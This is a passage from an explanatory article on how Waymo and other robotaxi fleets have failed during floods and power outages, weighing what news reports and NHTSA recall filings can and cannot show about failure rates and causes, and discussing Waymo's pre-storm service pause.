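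Other events have stopped many robotaxis at once. The Next Web reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars blocking junctions, and that more than a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic during an outage in Wuhan, China, in April 2026. It attributes neither incident to the weather. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this kind of failure. A test for storms would have to simulate the fleet, its support staff and the other traffic on the same flooding streets.

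An orderly withdrawal takes much longer than one car's seven seconds. If passengers need up to half an hour to finish their trips and the cars need another half an hour to reach a depot, the operator must decide to withdraw an hour before the streets flood. In San Francisco, the operator would have had to decide by 9:20 for its cars to be off Oak Street at 10:20, and probably earlier, because rain slows traffic.

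### What caused the failures, and how common are they?

Reports of stranded cars do not include the trips on which a car avoided a flood or stopped somewhere harmless. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Next Web, but most of these are in dry weather. The fallback's failure rate depends on how many times the cars have encountered a flooded road. Five strandings would be a failure rate of 25% in 20 such encounters and 0.1% in 5,000, yet news coverage could look the same in both cases.

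The coverage is also selective. People are more likely to film and share a driverless car blocking a flooded street than an ordinary car that has stalled. Other robotaxi failures may go unreported because the cars were empty and the company recovered them quietly. We therefore can't tell from news reports whether robotaxis cope with floods better or worse than human drivers do.

The public documents also do not establish that a learned component was at fault. The filing on the San Antonio incident leaves the description of the cause blank. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's later recall for driving into construction zones, does give a cause: giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The Next Web says the car in San Antonio had no rule requiring it to stop for water, and blames a reliance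 on hand-coded rules and detailed maps. This explanation does not appear in the regulator's documents, but if it were right, the failure would count against rules written by engineers more than against policies learned from data.

The link to a short weather record is weaker still. The San Antonio car detected the water, so its mistake did not depend on the storm being larger than any it was trained on. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that Waymo needed more data on floods and would probably have to train and simulate more. His comment fits the idea that the cars had too few examples to learn from, but he is an outside expert suggesting a remedy, and he did not identify the cause.

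Waymo could answer much of this from its logs. They should record how far away the San Antonio car was when it detected the water, how deep it estimated the water to be, and whether its software evaluated stopping. Engineers could then replay the approach in a closed-loop test, with the water at different depths and distances. Waymo could also calculate the missing failure rate by counting every flooded road its cars have encountered and sorting the encounters by outcome.

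### Pausing before the rain

Four days after the San Francisco flood, Waymo announced that it would suspend Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited official safety advisories, exceptionally high tides and forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain). City officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary travel, and Lurie welcomed Waymo's decision.

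This was a much better handover than the one on 18 November. The company could finish trips and park its cars on dry ground while the roads were open, so the outcome did not depend on how a car judged a flooded lane. But this approach works only for storms that forecasters expect, and it would probably not have helped in Atlanta. We also can't tell from a single pause how often such forecasts will be false alarms.

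According to the Miami Herald, Waymo says that its cars can drive in heavy rain and that it may pause them "out of an abundance of caution" when rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but thought that a robotaxi service would eventually have to work in bad weather, because everyone else has to. Frequent pauses could make that harder, because a fleet that stays in its depots during every serious storm collects almost no data on driving in floods. Waymo would have to get that data from simulation or from cars with a human at the wheel.
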